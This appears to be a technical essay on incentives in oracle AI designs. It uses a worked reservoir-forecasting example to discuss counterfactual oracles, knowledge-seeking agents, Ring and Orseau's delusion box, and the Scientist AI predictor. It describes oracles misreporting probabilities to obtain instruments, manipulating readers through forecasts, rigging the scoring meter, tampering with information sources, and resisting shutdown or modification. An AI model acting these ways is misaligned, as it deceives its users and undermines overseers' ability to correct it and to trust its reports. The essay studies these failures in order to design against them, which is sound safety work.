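Suppose people ask a well-respected system whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. If it says yes, investors may lose confidence and pull out, and the company may fail. The answer would then be correct, but it could have been wrong if nobody had read it. Traders' reactions to a share-price forecast can also make it wrong when it would otherwise have been right. By the second criterion, the system has an incentive to change the world state. This is an incentive for direct control because the path from the world state to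 the reward does not pass through the answer. The arrow from the answer to the world state means that the system can also influence that state through its answer.

This undermines one of the main reasons for building an oracle, which was that it would have little effect on the world. The extent depends on the question. An answer about last month's rainfall can't change that rainfall, so a graph for that question would have no arrow from the answer to the rainfall.

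### Asking first and answering second

The 2019 diagram has one decision, the answer, so it has no place for a request. We can add one by going back to the reservoir and giving the oracle two decisions. It first asks the company for something, which the company provides, and then states the probability of an overflow. Leaving aside any effect of the answer itself, the main paths are these:

- request → gauge reading → answer → score
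- request → overflow → score
- river → gauge reading, and river → overflow

The oracle also remembers its request when it answers. It has three options: ask for nothing, ask for the 80 per cent gauge, or ask the company to release enough water to make an overflow impossible.

| Request | Best answer | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Install the gauge | 0.632 after a high reading, 0.097 after a low one | 0.143 |
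| Release water | 0 | 0 |

The gauge improves the score only by changing the answer, so the incentive to ask for it is an incentive for information. The release improves the score mainly by directly controlling whether the reservoir overflows. If the oracle still answered 0.3 after a release, its loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.09, because the reservoir would never overflow. Changing the answer to 0 would remove the remaining 0.09.

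If the gauge and the release carry the same penalty, an oracle that cares only about accuracy ranks the release first. No instrument could reverse that ranking, because the release already removes all doubt and even a perfect gauge could only match it. The oracle prefers the gauge if the release carries a penalty at least 0.143 larger per question, or if the company can release only a little water. A partial release that lowered the chance of an overflow to 0.2 would leave an expected loss of 0.16, more than with the gauge. The release would have to bring the chance below about 0.17 to beat the gauge.

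The company might welcome the release in a wet month, but in a drought the release would waste drinking water, which the score doesn't measure. The score is also no better for a safe reservoir than for a flooded valley. If the oracle could have the spillway blocked so that an overflow was certain, it would answer 1 and its loss would again be 0.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle to remove an oracle's reason to manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe how it works. After the oracle has given its answer, a random event decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure". Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle against it. In symbols, the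 reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets the highest expected reward by stating the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

Everitt and colleagues draw this as two graphs, one for when people read the answer and one for when nobody does. In the first, the answer affects the world, but no arrows lead into the reward because it is always zero. In the second, the reward depends on the world, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both the means of changing the world and a reason to do so.

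Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company due to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from the hidden predictions. Its error fell to zero on those but not on the public ones, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if nobody saw its predictions.

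Under the same formula, an oracle scored on its public predictions could eliminate its error by predicting 10.5 for that company, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. That prediction would inflate the profit by three quarters. The counterfactual oracle avoids this by predicting 6, although 6 is a less accurate forecast of the profit once people have read it.

This is a familiar machine-learning procedure, described in the title of one forum post: *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Paul Christiano describes a similar procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any case may be chosen for training after the system has handled it, whereas a fixed dataset exists before the system answers anything.

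The design requires an automatic scorer that is hard to manipulate. It also requires that, after an erasure, people do not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. This would be hard to enforce between rival firms. If two banks run counterfactual oracles and hide answers on different days, each oracle learns from days when the public is acting on the other's forecasts.

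### What happens to requests

In the previous section, the oracle believed 0.3 but said 0.5 to get the company to install a gauge. Suppose the company now hides and scores one answer in ten. If the oracle's reward depends on a single answer, misreporting still gains it nothing.

If the reward adds up over many weeks, hiding answers does not remove the incentive to misreport. Saying 0.5 this week adds 0.04 to the oracle's loss one time in ten, or 0.004 on average. Nine times in ten, the company reads the answer and installs the gauge, which then reduces the loss by 0.067 on each later question that counts. Only one question in ten counts, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.067 = 0.006 per later question, and a single later question is enough to outweigh the 0.004. The protection therefore requires hiding the answers and also, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, making the oracle care only about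 its score on the current answer.

Suppose instead that the oracle can make an open request in its answer, by adding a sentence such as "a gauge would help" below its number, and that the scorer considers only the number. With a one-answer horizon, the sentence doesn't affect the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to include it or leave it out. Whether it appears depends on other things, such as how the developers trained the system to write.

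Hiding the answer doesn't affect requests that the company carries out before the oracle answers. It deletes the arrow from the answer to the reservoir, but the gauge and the released water don't depend on anyone reading the answer. In the weeks that count, the expected losses are still 0.21, 0.143 and 0, and the release still ranks first. The same is true for an oracle that looks things up on the web or orders equipment before it answers. A counterfactual oracle with a separate channel for requests therefore has the same reasons as an ordinary one to ask for measurement and control.

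How often the company makes the deduction for a request also matters. If it deducts 0.05 every week for the gauge but scores only one answer in ten, the average gain from the gauge falls to 0.0067 per week, and the oracle does better without it. If the company makes the deduction only in the weeks it scores, the comparison is again between a gain of 0.067 and a deduction of 0.05.

The company could go further and ignore all requests in the weeks that count. That would remove the incentive to ask for a release, but also the incentive to ask for a gauge. It could instead install gauges in those weeks but refuse releases. Someone would then have to separate requests to measure from requests to intervene, and a request for a gauge would be both if installing it disturbs the bank.

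The company could also leave the requests alone and change what it scores the oracle against. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) suggest something similar in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* for a system that chooses which posts to show people online. A system rewarded for clicks has an incentive to change people's opinions if that makes them click more. They would reward it for the clicks it predicts people would have made if their opinions had stayed the same. The water company could score the oracle against what the reservoir would have done without the request. Requesting a release would then not improve the oracle's score, but requesting a gauge still would.

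This is difficult because nobody observes what would have happened. *Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique by Gorman and Armstrong, uses Gorman's example of a computer game that matches new players with opponents. Losing to an expert with a flashy, expensive mace makes a player overrate maces, and also teaches the player how to use one. The designers want the system to predict what players would buy if they learned to use the mace without overrating it. But the two changes always occur together in its data, so it has no record of such players. It may attribute the purchases entirely to the new skill and keep choosing the opponent with the mace. Similarly, if the reservoir crew always releases some water when it installs a gauge, the company has no records of a week with a gauge and no release.

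The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem because the company picks random weeks in which nobody reads the answer. Those weeks really happen, so the company can simply look at the reservoir.

### Having a use for control and having the means

The 2019 definition of an intervention incentive includes changes that a system cannot bring about. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out that a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and that a pilot would similarly have an incentive to observe the altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair. They propose a narrower "control incentive", which requires the variable to lie on a path from the system's decision to its utility. The system has a control incentive on a variable if, under every best policy, expected utility would change if the variable took the value it would have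 had under a different decision, while the actual decision kept all its other effects.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive". In reply to Gorman and Armstrong, the researchers explained that they chose the new name to distinguish control as a means to a goal from control as a side effect, and agreed that a system can still influence a variable it has no such incentive to control. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater, because a system might learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

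Under the narrower definition, the fitness system has no instrumental control incentive on the firmware. It would benefit from an update, but its recommendation about calories doesn't alter software. The reservoir oracle has such an incentive on both the gauge reading and the overflow, because its request can affect them. The ordinary question-answering system also has one on the world state, but the counterfactual oracle does not, whether or not people read its answer.

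The broader definition is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt and colleagues mention a sequence of button presses that makes a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. A diagram drawn by the game's designers would have had no arrow from the buttons to the program. By looking for intervention incentives on things that seem out of reach, a designer can learn which missing arrows would do the most harm.

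### Strength, and more than one decision

A graph shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The 80 per cent and 65 per cent gauges have the same graph, although the first reduces expected Brier loss by about four times as much as the second.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can overestimate incentives, but they hope this is rare. Almost every set of probabilities makes d-connected variables dependent, and they expect a similar result for incentives. The reservoir example suggests that how rare these overestimates are depends on the form of the answer. If the oracle can only say yes or no, every gauge with a reliability between 30 and 70 per cent is worthless, which is too wide a range to count as rare. If it states a probability and is scored by Brier loss, a gauge is worthless only when its reliability is exactly 50 per cent.

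The method also assumes that the system chooses perfectly, that its beliefs match the diagram, and that it reasons causally. An oracle that wrongly believed the gauge was broken would not ask for it, whatever the diagram showed.

The 2019 theorems cover only a single decision, so they don't apply directly to an oracle that makes a request and then answers. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) describes two ways to handle this. One is to hold all the decisions but one fixed. This gives a misleading result in the reservoir example, because if the oracle's answer is fixed at 0.3, a gauge can't improve it and the oracle appears to have no use for evidence. The other is to treat the request and the rule for answering as a single decision. That gives the right losses, but it no longer shows which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to.

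van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, found the first complete test for observations in diagrams with several decisions. You delete an information arrow that can't carry anything useful, check whether this has made another arrow useless, and repeat until none are left to delete. An observation can be valuable exactly when its arrow survives. The hard part of the proof was that an earlier decision may not need an observation if a later one can use it instead. The test requires the diagram to be "soluble", which means that the best rule for each decision can be worked out without knowing what rules the earlier decisions followed. An oracle that remembers everything meets this condition. In the reservoir diagram the arrow from the gauge reading to the answer survives, as it should.

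The theorem leaves out the memory of past decisions. The reservoir oracle does not need to remember its request, because it can choose one in advance and always answer accordingly. But a forgetful system may need to remember what it did. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the first decision maker sees a coin, the second sees only the first one's decision, and they are rewarded if the second names the coin correctly. If the first decision copies the coin, the second decision maker can always be right. If it could not see the first decision, it would be right half the time. Similarly, an oracle that forgot its old gauge readings could gain by storing them in the wording of its requests. A complete test for when information is valuable to forgetful systems remains an open problem.

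These results are about observing. For problems with several decisions, van Merwijk and colleagues left the value of control and instrumental control incentives to future work, so the arithmetic, not a general theorem, supports ranking the release above the gauge.

Dividing an oracle into parts can also hide an incentive. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) analyses a common design in which a "critic" predicts the reward for each possible action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose an action. By the single-agent criterion, neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world. But the paper proves that the pair can be modelled as one agent whose utility is the reward, and that agent has such an incentive. Suppose the water company built its oracle this way, with one part predicting the score after each request and the other picking the request with the best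 prediction. An engineer who checked each part separately would find no incentive to control the reservoir, even though the two parts together would ask for the release.

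## Agents built to seek knowledge

A gauge is useful to the reservoir oracle only because its readings improve the oracle's score. Theorists have also studied agents whose only goal is to learn. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) defines an agent that needs no teacher or reward and explores its world as well as it can. This agent works properly only in worlds without randomness, so *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents a successor for worlds that contain it.

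Both agents come from the theory developed around AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. At each step an agent acts and then receives an observation. It has a list of hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the most ambitious version, the list includes every world that a computer program could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. No real computer could do these calculations exactly. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe such agents as models of rational behaviour rather than practical algorithms.

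### Two measures of what there is to learn

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write out both agents' goals. Orseau's 2011 agent is an entropy-seeker, and the 2013 agent is an information-seeker. In slightly simplified notation, the entropy-seeker chooses its actions to maximize

H(π) = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e),

and the information-seeker chooses them to maximize

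G(π) = Σ w(ν) Σₑ ν(e) log₂ [ν(e) / ξ(e)], with the outer sum over all hypotheses ν.

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. The letter e stands for one possible series of observations from now until the last step the agent plans for, and Σₑ sums over all such series. Each ν is a hypothesis, w(ν) is its current probability, and ν(e) is the probability it gives to e if the agent follows π. The agent's overall prediction, ξ(e), is the average of ν(e) over the hypotheses, weighted by w(ν).

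H is the agent's uncertainty, in bits, about what it will observe. G is how much information it expects to gain about which hypothesis is true. The difference between them is noise, the uncertainty about the observations that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the true hypothesis. A world without chance has no noise, so the two agents prefer the same actions there.

Suppose an agent can flip a bent coin or pull a lever. The coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and the agent considers both equally likely. The lever either always lights a lamp or never does, and the agent thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the lever works.

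| Next action | Value to the entropy-seeker (bits) | Value to the information-seeker (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First flip of the coin | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| Another flip, after 30 heads and 20 tails | 0.973 | 0.002 |
| First pull of the lever | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Second pull of the lever | 0 | 0 |

The entropy-seeker flips the coin forever and never finds out whether the lever works. Even if it knew the coin's bias, each flip would be worth 0.971 bits, while the lever is worth 0.881 bits and only once. Planning further ahead wouldn't change this, because replacing any flip with a pull lowers the total.

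An information-seeker that looks one step ahead pulls the lever once, immediately, and then flips the coin, which it can still learn from. After 30 heads and 20 tails, it is 98 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, and it would switch to any other source that offered more than 0.002 bits of information. If each flip carried even a small penalty, it would eventually stop flipping.

In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau admitted that his 2011 agent might get addicted to noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2017) produced this behaviour in a simulated 10-by-10 maze, where a tile beside the starting point gave out random symbols. An entropy-seeking agent stayed to watch the symbols, while an information-seeking agent left to explore.

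Aslanides also tried a maze whose only random element was a dispenser that gave a reward 75 per cent of the time. When the agents had to learn about each tile separately, the information-seeker visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles in 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs. The entropy-seeker visited 72.7 per cent. Noise may not explain the whole gap, since Aslanides suspects the approximate planning method handled the entropy-seeker badly. A variant of the entropy-seeker with a bounded measure of surprise visited 86.9 per cent.

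When the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser, the information-seeker's average fell to 77.2 per cent. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so every action had zero value and the program picked among them at random. It would have had no reason to avoid a harmful action if one had been available. The entropy-seeker stayed at the dispenser to watch the random payouts, and so collected more reward than an agent designed to seek reward. Aslanides found no satisfactory explanation for the reward-seeker's poor result.

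### Predicting the results of actions not taken

Leike and Hutter summarise proofs that both agents are "strongly asymptotically optimal" in every computable world without chance. This means that the value of each agent's actions, by its own measure, eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. Orseau and colleagues proved that, in computable worlds with chance, the information-seeker also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

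A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to try an action as long as its plausible hypotheses disagree about what the action would do, because trying it would bring information. Roughly speaking, the agent can neglect an action indefinitely only when it has little left to learn from it. AIXI also learns to predict how well its own policy will do, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

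People often need an oracle to predict what would happen if they changed a routine. Suppose a water company always opens its spillway after heavy rain. An oracle that watched this routine for years could forecast overflows very well and still be unable to predict what would happen if the spillway stayed shut. This gap doesn't make the oracle's forecasts less accurate if the company only asks about ordinary weeks. But to find out whether the company can retire the spillway, somebody may have to leave it shut after heavy rain.

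The proofs guarantee success only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes, and they assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Even then, observation cannot settle every question. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which fits all the evidence until Wednesday. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can converge on a nearly optimal policy for the agent if it runs for long enough, but there is generally no way to tell when it has.

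### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau showed how differently an agent that seeks correct predictions and one that seeks knowledge might behave if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to alter or replace them. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that already had good reason to believe such a box existed.

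| What the agent seeks | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Yes | It can set the reward to the maximum |
| Observations that count as reaching a goal | Yes | The box can display them sooner than the world would |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that it cannot get wrong |
| Knowledge, by ruling out hypotheses | Not consistently | It learns nothing from observations it wrote itself |

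The prediction-seeker has to replace all its observations, because any glimpse of a complicated world might lead to an error, while the reward-seeker needs to alter only its reward and can still observe everything else. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a prediction-seeker might jump into a trap where it observes the same thing whatever it does, since its predictions there would be perfect. The knowledge-seeker would see no value in such a trap. Orseau thinks knowledge, unlike reward, cannot be faked, because an agent would already know anything it planted for itself to find.

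Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" rather than proofs. They also use the 2011 version of the knowledge-seeking agent and consider only deterministic worlds. If the box could generate random numbers, it might hold this agent's attention just as the detuned television would.

They then let the world rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. The prediction-seeker now has to look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to errors. The knowledge-seeker has a reason to protect its code as well, because it needs that code to keep choosing informative actions. An agent that is immune to the box therefore may not accept being switched off or modified.

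The box would help an oracle only if it also covered the instrument that supplies the correct answers. A prediction-seeker predicts its own observations, whereas the water company's oracle predicts an event that the company checks. If the oracle fed itself a low gauge reading every week, its overflow forecasts would become less accurate and its score would fall. But suppose the company scores forecasts automatically against a water-level meter, and the oracle can reprogram the meter to report no overflow every week. The oracle would then get a perfect score by forecasting a probability of zero each time, whatever the weather. The company should therefore keep the scoring meter out of the oracle's reach, even if it lets the oracle request other instruments freely.

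### A predictable world or a surprising one

The two aims can also conflict when nobody tampers with observations. In the reservoir example, suppose that an overflow depends only on how much snow is in the hills, and that the oracle's 0.3 reflects its uncertainty about the snow. An oracle that seeks only accuracy would still rank a release of water first, but an information-seeker would prefer not to release water, because it expects to gain 0.881 bits about the snow by watching whether the reservoir overflows. After a release, it would see no overflow and learn nothing.

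Suppose someone could disturb the bank and raise the chance of an overflow to 0.5. This would increase the accuracy-seeker's expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25, but it would also increase the value the entropy-seeker places on watching the reservoir from 0.881 bits to 1 bit. For the information-seeker, the value of the disturbance would depend on the source of the extra uncertainty. Disturbing the bank would be an experiment if its failure depended on some unknown property of the soil, but would only add noise if the bank gave way purely at random.

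An accuracy-seeker that can influence outcomes therefore favours a world it already finds easy to predict, while a knowledge-seeker favours one that can still surprise it. The two goals no longer conflict if the oracle cannot influence the overflow and must forecast it under the logarithmic score. The 80 per cent gauge then raises the oracle's expected score by 0.236 bits, which is also the amount of information it provides about the overflow.

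### Trying everything, including the fatal

A knowledge-seeker that seeks surprises could be dangerous, and so could a reward-seeker that explores thoroughly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied reward-seekers that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable world. They proved that, under one main assumption, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible to such an agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction. Because even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, Cohen and colleagues regard incapacitation as a serious loss of ability in the real world.

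The assumption, called "No Heaven", is that the agent can't end up receiving nearly maximal rewards for ever. To see how the proof works, suppose the agent has tried some course of action 99 times with poor results. Some computable world matches its experience exactly but gives maximal rewards for ever after the hundredth attempt. An agent that must become optimal in every computable world can't ignore this possibility, so it has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and with unlimited attempts the chance falls to zero.

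Optimality in this sense is weaker than it sounds. Aslanides notes that an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because no other policy would do better from there. The theorem also can't be used to predict when the disaster would happen.

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't guaranteed to be optimal everywhere and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can always take a reward of 0.5. The alternative gives no reward before some unknown date and a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. Trying the alternative at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the certain 0.5. It may miss the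 higher reward, but stopping is sensible given its evidence.

The theorem does not directly cover agents that seek only knowledge. Orseau and colleagues showed that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have little to learn. Avoiding traps protects the agent's own opportunities to learn, but it does not protect other people. For example, an agent whose computers stand on a hill could flood a valley to see how the water spreads. The flood would not trap the agent and might be very informative.

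Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over falls to zero. They prefer this to letting the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions, because the agent might propose a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions that the mentor would never have stumbled on, and the mentor might not recognise the danger. Operators who review an oracle's requests for experiments face the same problem. They can refuse a request to flood a valley, but they may approve a harmful laboratory procedure that none of them would have thought of.

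### Information as a means

The reservoir oracle lacks the open-ended curiosity of these agents. If the company asks only about overflows, the bent coin and the lever are of no use to it. If the company asked every week whether the coin would land heads, learning the coin's bias would cut the expected Brier loss per question from 0.25 to 0.24. An information-seeker values that knowledge even if nobody ever asks about the coin. Its value to the oracle depends on how many questions about the coin are still to come, and a large enough penalty for flipping would outweigh it.

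The theorems don't show that an accuracy-seeking oracle will explore everything. We don't have to require it to become optimal in every computable world. Without that requirement, it can stop exploring when it expects to lose more than it gains by continuing, as AIXI does. We also can't assume that it shares the knowledge-seeker's immunity to the delusion box, because an oracle that wants a good score may prefer a rigged meter or an empty reservoir.

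The difference narrows as the range of questions widens. An oracle that expects thousands of questions on unknown subjects can use knowledge about almost anything, and if its actions carry no penalty, it has little reason to stop gathering it. A developer could also turn an oracle into a partial knowledge-seeker by adding a bonus for information gained. At a bonus of 0.2 units of score per bit, the first pull of the lever would be worth about 0.176 to the oracle, although the lever has nothing to do with the reservoir. A gauge reading would be worth only about 0.114, with 0.067 for accuracy and 0.047 for information.

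## Scientist AI: a predictor kept apart from the choice of experiments

A developer can seek better evidence without rewarding the oracle for gathering it. One program can answer questions while another proposes experiments, and people can decide which experiments to carry out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system along these lines, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to build AI that serves the public interest, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argued formally that the system's central predictor is unlikely to acquire goals of its own.

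In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described Scientist AI as similar to an oracle, and they shared the worry that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable. In their view, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals, and to act only by stating probabilities.

### From weighted theories to proposed experiments

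Scientist AI has two main parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and the inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to explain the division. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on games generated from the rules. Similarly, they expect the world model to need real data to learn how the world behaves, while the inference machine can learn from examples that the world model generates.

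A theory's weight depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. Suppose the water company wants to know whether an underground channel carries rain from the hills into its reservoir. The theory with a channel takes two more bits than the theory without one, so they start with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the company's records are 1.7 times as probable under the channel theory as under the other, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7.

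To learn more, the company could pour dye into a sinkhole in the hills and watch for it in the reservoir. Suppose the dye appears within a day with probability 0.8 if there is a channel and 0.2 if there is not, since some may arrive by river. Scientist AI would judge this test by its expected information gain about the theories. A second neural network learns to estimate that gain, and each of its training examples takes three steps to make:

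1. An exploratory version of the experiment generator proposes an experiment, in this case the dye test.
2. The world model draws a theory at random according to the weights.
3. Scientist AI makes up a result, assuming that the theory is true and that somebody has performed the experiment.

The training target is log₂ of the probability of that result under the chosen theory, divided by its average probability over all the theories.

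| Theory drawn | Made-up result | How often | Training target (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Dye appears | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Channel | No dye | 0.06 | −1.63 |
| No channel | Dye appears | 0.14 | −0.93 |
| No channel | No dye | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The estimator receives only the description of the experiment, so if it minimises squared error, it learns the average of these targets. This average is the expected information gain, 0.236 bits, the same as for the 80 per cent gauge because the probabilities are the same. The estimator can learn this without anyone running the dye experiment.

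The experiment generator then trains on the estimator's figures. It uses a generative flow network, which samples options in proportion to a reward instead of always choosing the best one. If a weaker dye test gave the right result only 65 per cent of the time, it would be worth 0.056 bits, and the generator would propose it about a quarter as often as the better test.

Like the information-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues, which values the same quantity, the generator could propose flooding a valley to see how the water spreads. Scientist AI therefore checks each proposal for harm. It estimates the probability that the experiment would violate at least one of several plausible readings of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if that probability is too high. Averaging over theories makes this check more cautious. If a theory with a weight of 0.1 implies that shutting the spillway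 in a storm would destroy the dam, the estimated risk is at least 0.1, even if every other theory implies that the dam would hold.

The check can't account for a theory that the world model has never generated. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and they accept that it may miss some good theories. People run or simulate the experiments that pass the check. The results go into the data, the weights change, and the cycle starts again.

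### Training on records that are already fixed

The 2026 argument concerns the predictor, the part that answers questions. Its main requirement is consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on how the predictor's answers affect the world. The procedure first sorts the data, treating measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proved theorems as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a claim somebody made. If a newspaper says in May that a dam is safe, the dataset records that the newspaper made this claim in May, and the predictor must still work out whether the dam is safe.

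The developers then freeze the dataset. The dataset and the starting weights of the theories together determine one correct probability for each properly posed question. Training reduces a loss that is zero only when the predictor gives all these probabilities. If the company's records imply a 0.3 chance of an overflow next week, the predictor gets a perfect score on that question by answering 0.3, whether or not the reservoir later overflows.

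This differs from the earlier reservoir examples, where an oracle that answered 0.3 could still improve its expected score by adding a gauge or releasing water. The predictor's loss measures only how far its answer is from what the records imply. Remaining doubt about the river does not increase this loss, so the predictor has no incentive for information or for direct control.

To preserve this, Bengio and colleagues don't let the objective, the updates or the choice of which version to keep depend on the consequences of deployed answers. Developers normally save several copies of a model during training. Under this rule, they can compare the copies on the frozen records, but they can't choose one because its public forecasts came true.

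The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats publishing an answer as an intervention, or outside change, and gets no training signal from the effects. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for an answer that will still be correct after people have read it. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation, that answer is 10.5 for a company that was due to make a profit of 6. Publishing it inflates the profit, but the scaffold picks it by a rule that engineers can inspect. If several answers would each come true once published, the scaffold chooses between them by stated criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm.

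Anything observed after the dataset is frozen can enter training only as an ordinary record in a larger dataset for a later run. The predictor can still use today's gauge reading if the question includes it, but the reading can't reward the current predictor for having persuaded somebody to install the gauge. Bengio and colleagues conclude that attempts to manipulate future data collection are "unrewarded by the current training signal". This is true by construction for a single run that follows all the rules. A predictor might still happen to have a manipulative tendency, because training can leave unrewarded patterns in place.

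They also offer a mathematical test that uses symmetries between possible futures. In their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct once published. A predictor could steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above.

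Only the labels distinguish up from down in the example, so a predictor that passes the test must treat the two alike. If it forecasts 3/4 when the number is 5, it must forecast 1/4 when the number is −5. This rules out steering to 10 from both 5 and −5, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it still allows steering to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

The mirror symmetry also permits a predictor that forecasts 3/4 at every positive number and 1/4 at every negative one. These forecasts would make the actual moves away from 0 more predictable, reducing their expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.1875. So the symmetry alone can't exclude every way of making the world easier to forecast. The frozen records and the ban on rewarding consequences remove the gain from doing so.

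### What happens over several runs

Suppose the water company trains ten predictors on the same records and they perform equally well. For an ungauged reservoir, nine forecast 0.3 and one, through an accident of training, forecasts 0.5. The company assigns each predictor its own identical reservoir and installs a gauge that is right 80 per cent of the time wherever the first forecast is 0.5. The mistaken predictor has a Brier loss of 0.25 in the first week, but an expected loss of 0.143 in each of the remaining 51 weeks if it uses the readings correctly. Its average loss over the year is 0.145, against 0.21 for the others.

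If the company then keeps the predictor with the best record, it will probably choose the one whose error brought in the gauge. This selection between runs favours the predictor's effect on data collection, even though nobody rewarded that effect during training and the predictor need not have planned it. If the company copies the winner's settings into the next ten predictors and repeats the process for years, it may end up with predictors that reliably bring in gauges.

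The 2026 definition excludes this, because it forbids deployment outcomes from influencing the choice of future predictors. A company would find this rule hard to follow, because customers compare forecasting services by how their forecasts turned out, and managers usually fund the version that customers prefer. To comply, the company would have to compare its predictors only on frozen records, even when it could see which one had done better since then.

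Records can also become misleading over several runs without any selection. If a predictor wrongly gives a remote dam a 0.02 chance of overflowing, the company may decide not to install a gauge there. Without a gauge, the next dataset has no readings from the dam, and the next predictor repeats the mistake. Bengio and colleagues' case for accuracy assumes that data become more informative about the true causes as they accumulate. The predictor has no incentive to make this happen, so the experiment generator and the people who use it have to.

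### Tampering with the source of information

Unlike the predictor, the experiment generator scores higher when it gains more information. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information gain. They propose excluding tampering from the experiments it may consider. They also propose treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which it plans, so that a plan to rewrite its code can achieve nothing in that world.

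An exact calculation of information gain gives the generator no credit for rigging an instrument. If a dye detector always shows red, a red reading is equally likely under both theories, so the information gain is zero. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent had no reason to keep using the delusion box for the same reason. But the generator relies on a neural network's estimates, which can be wrong.

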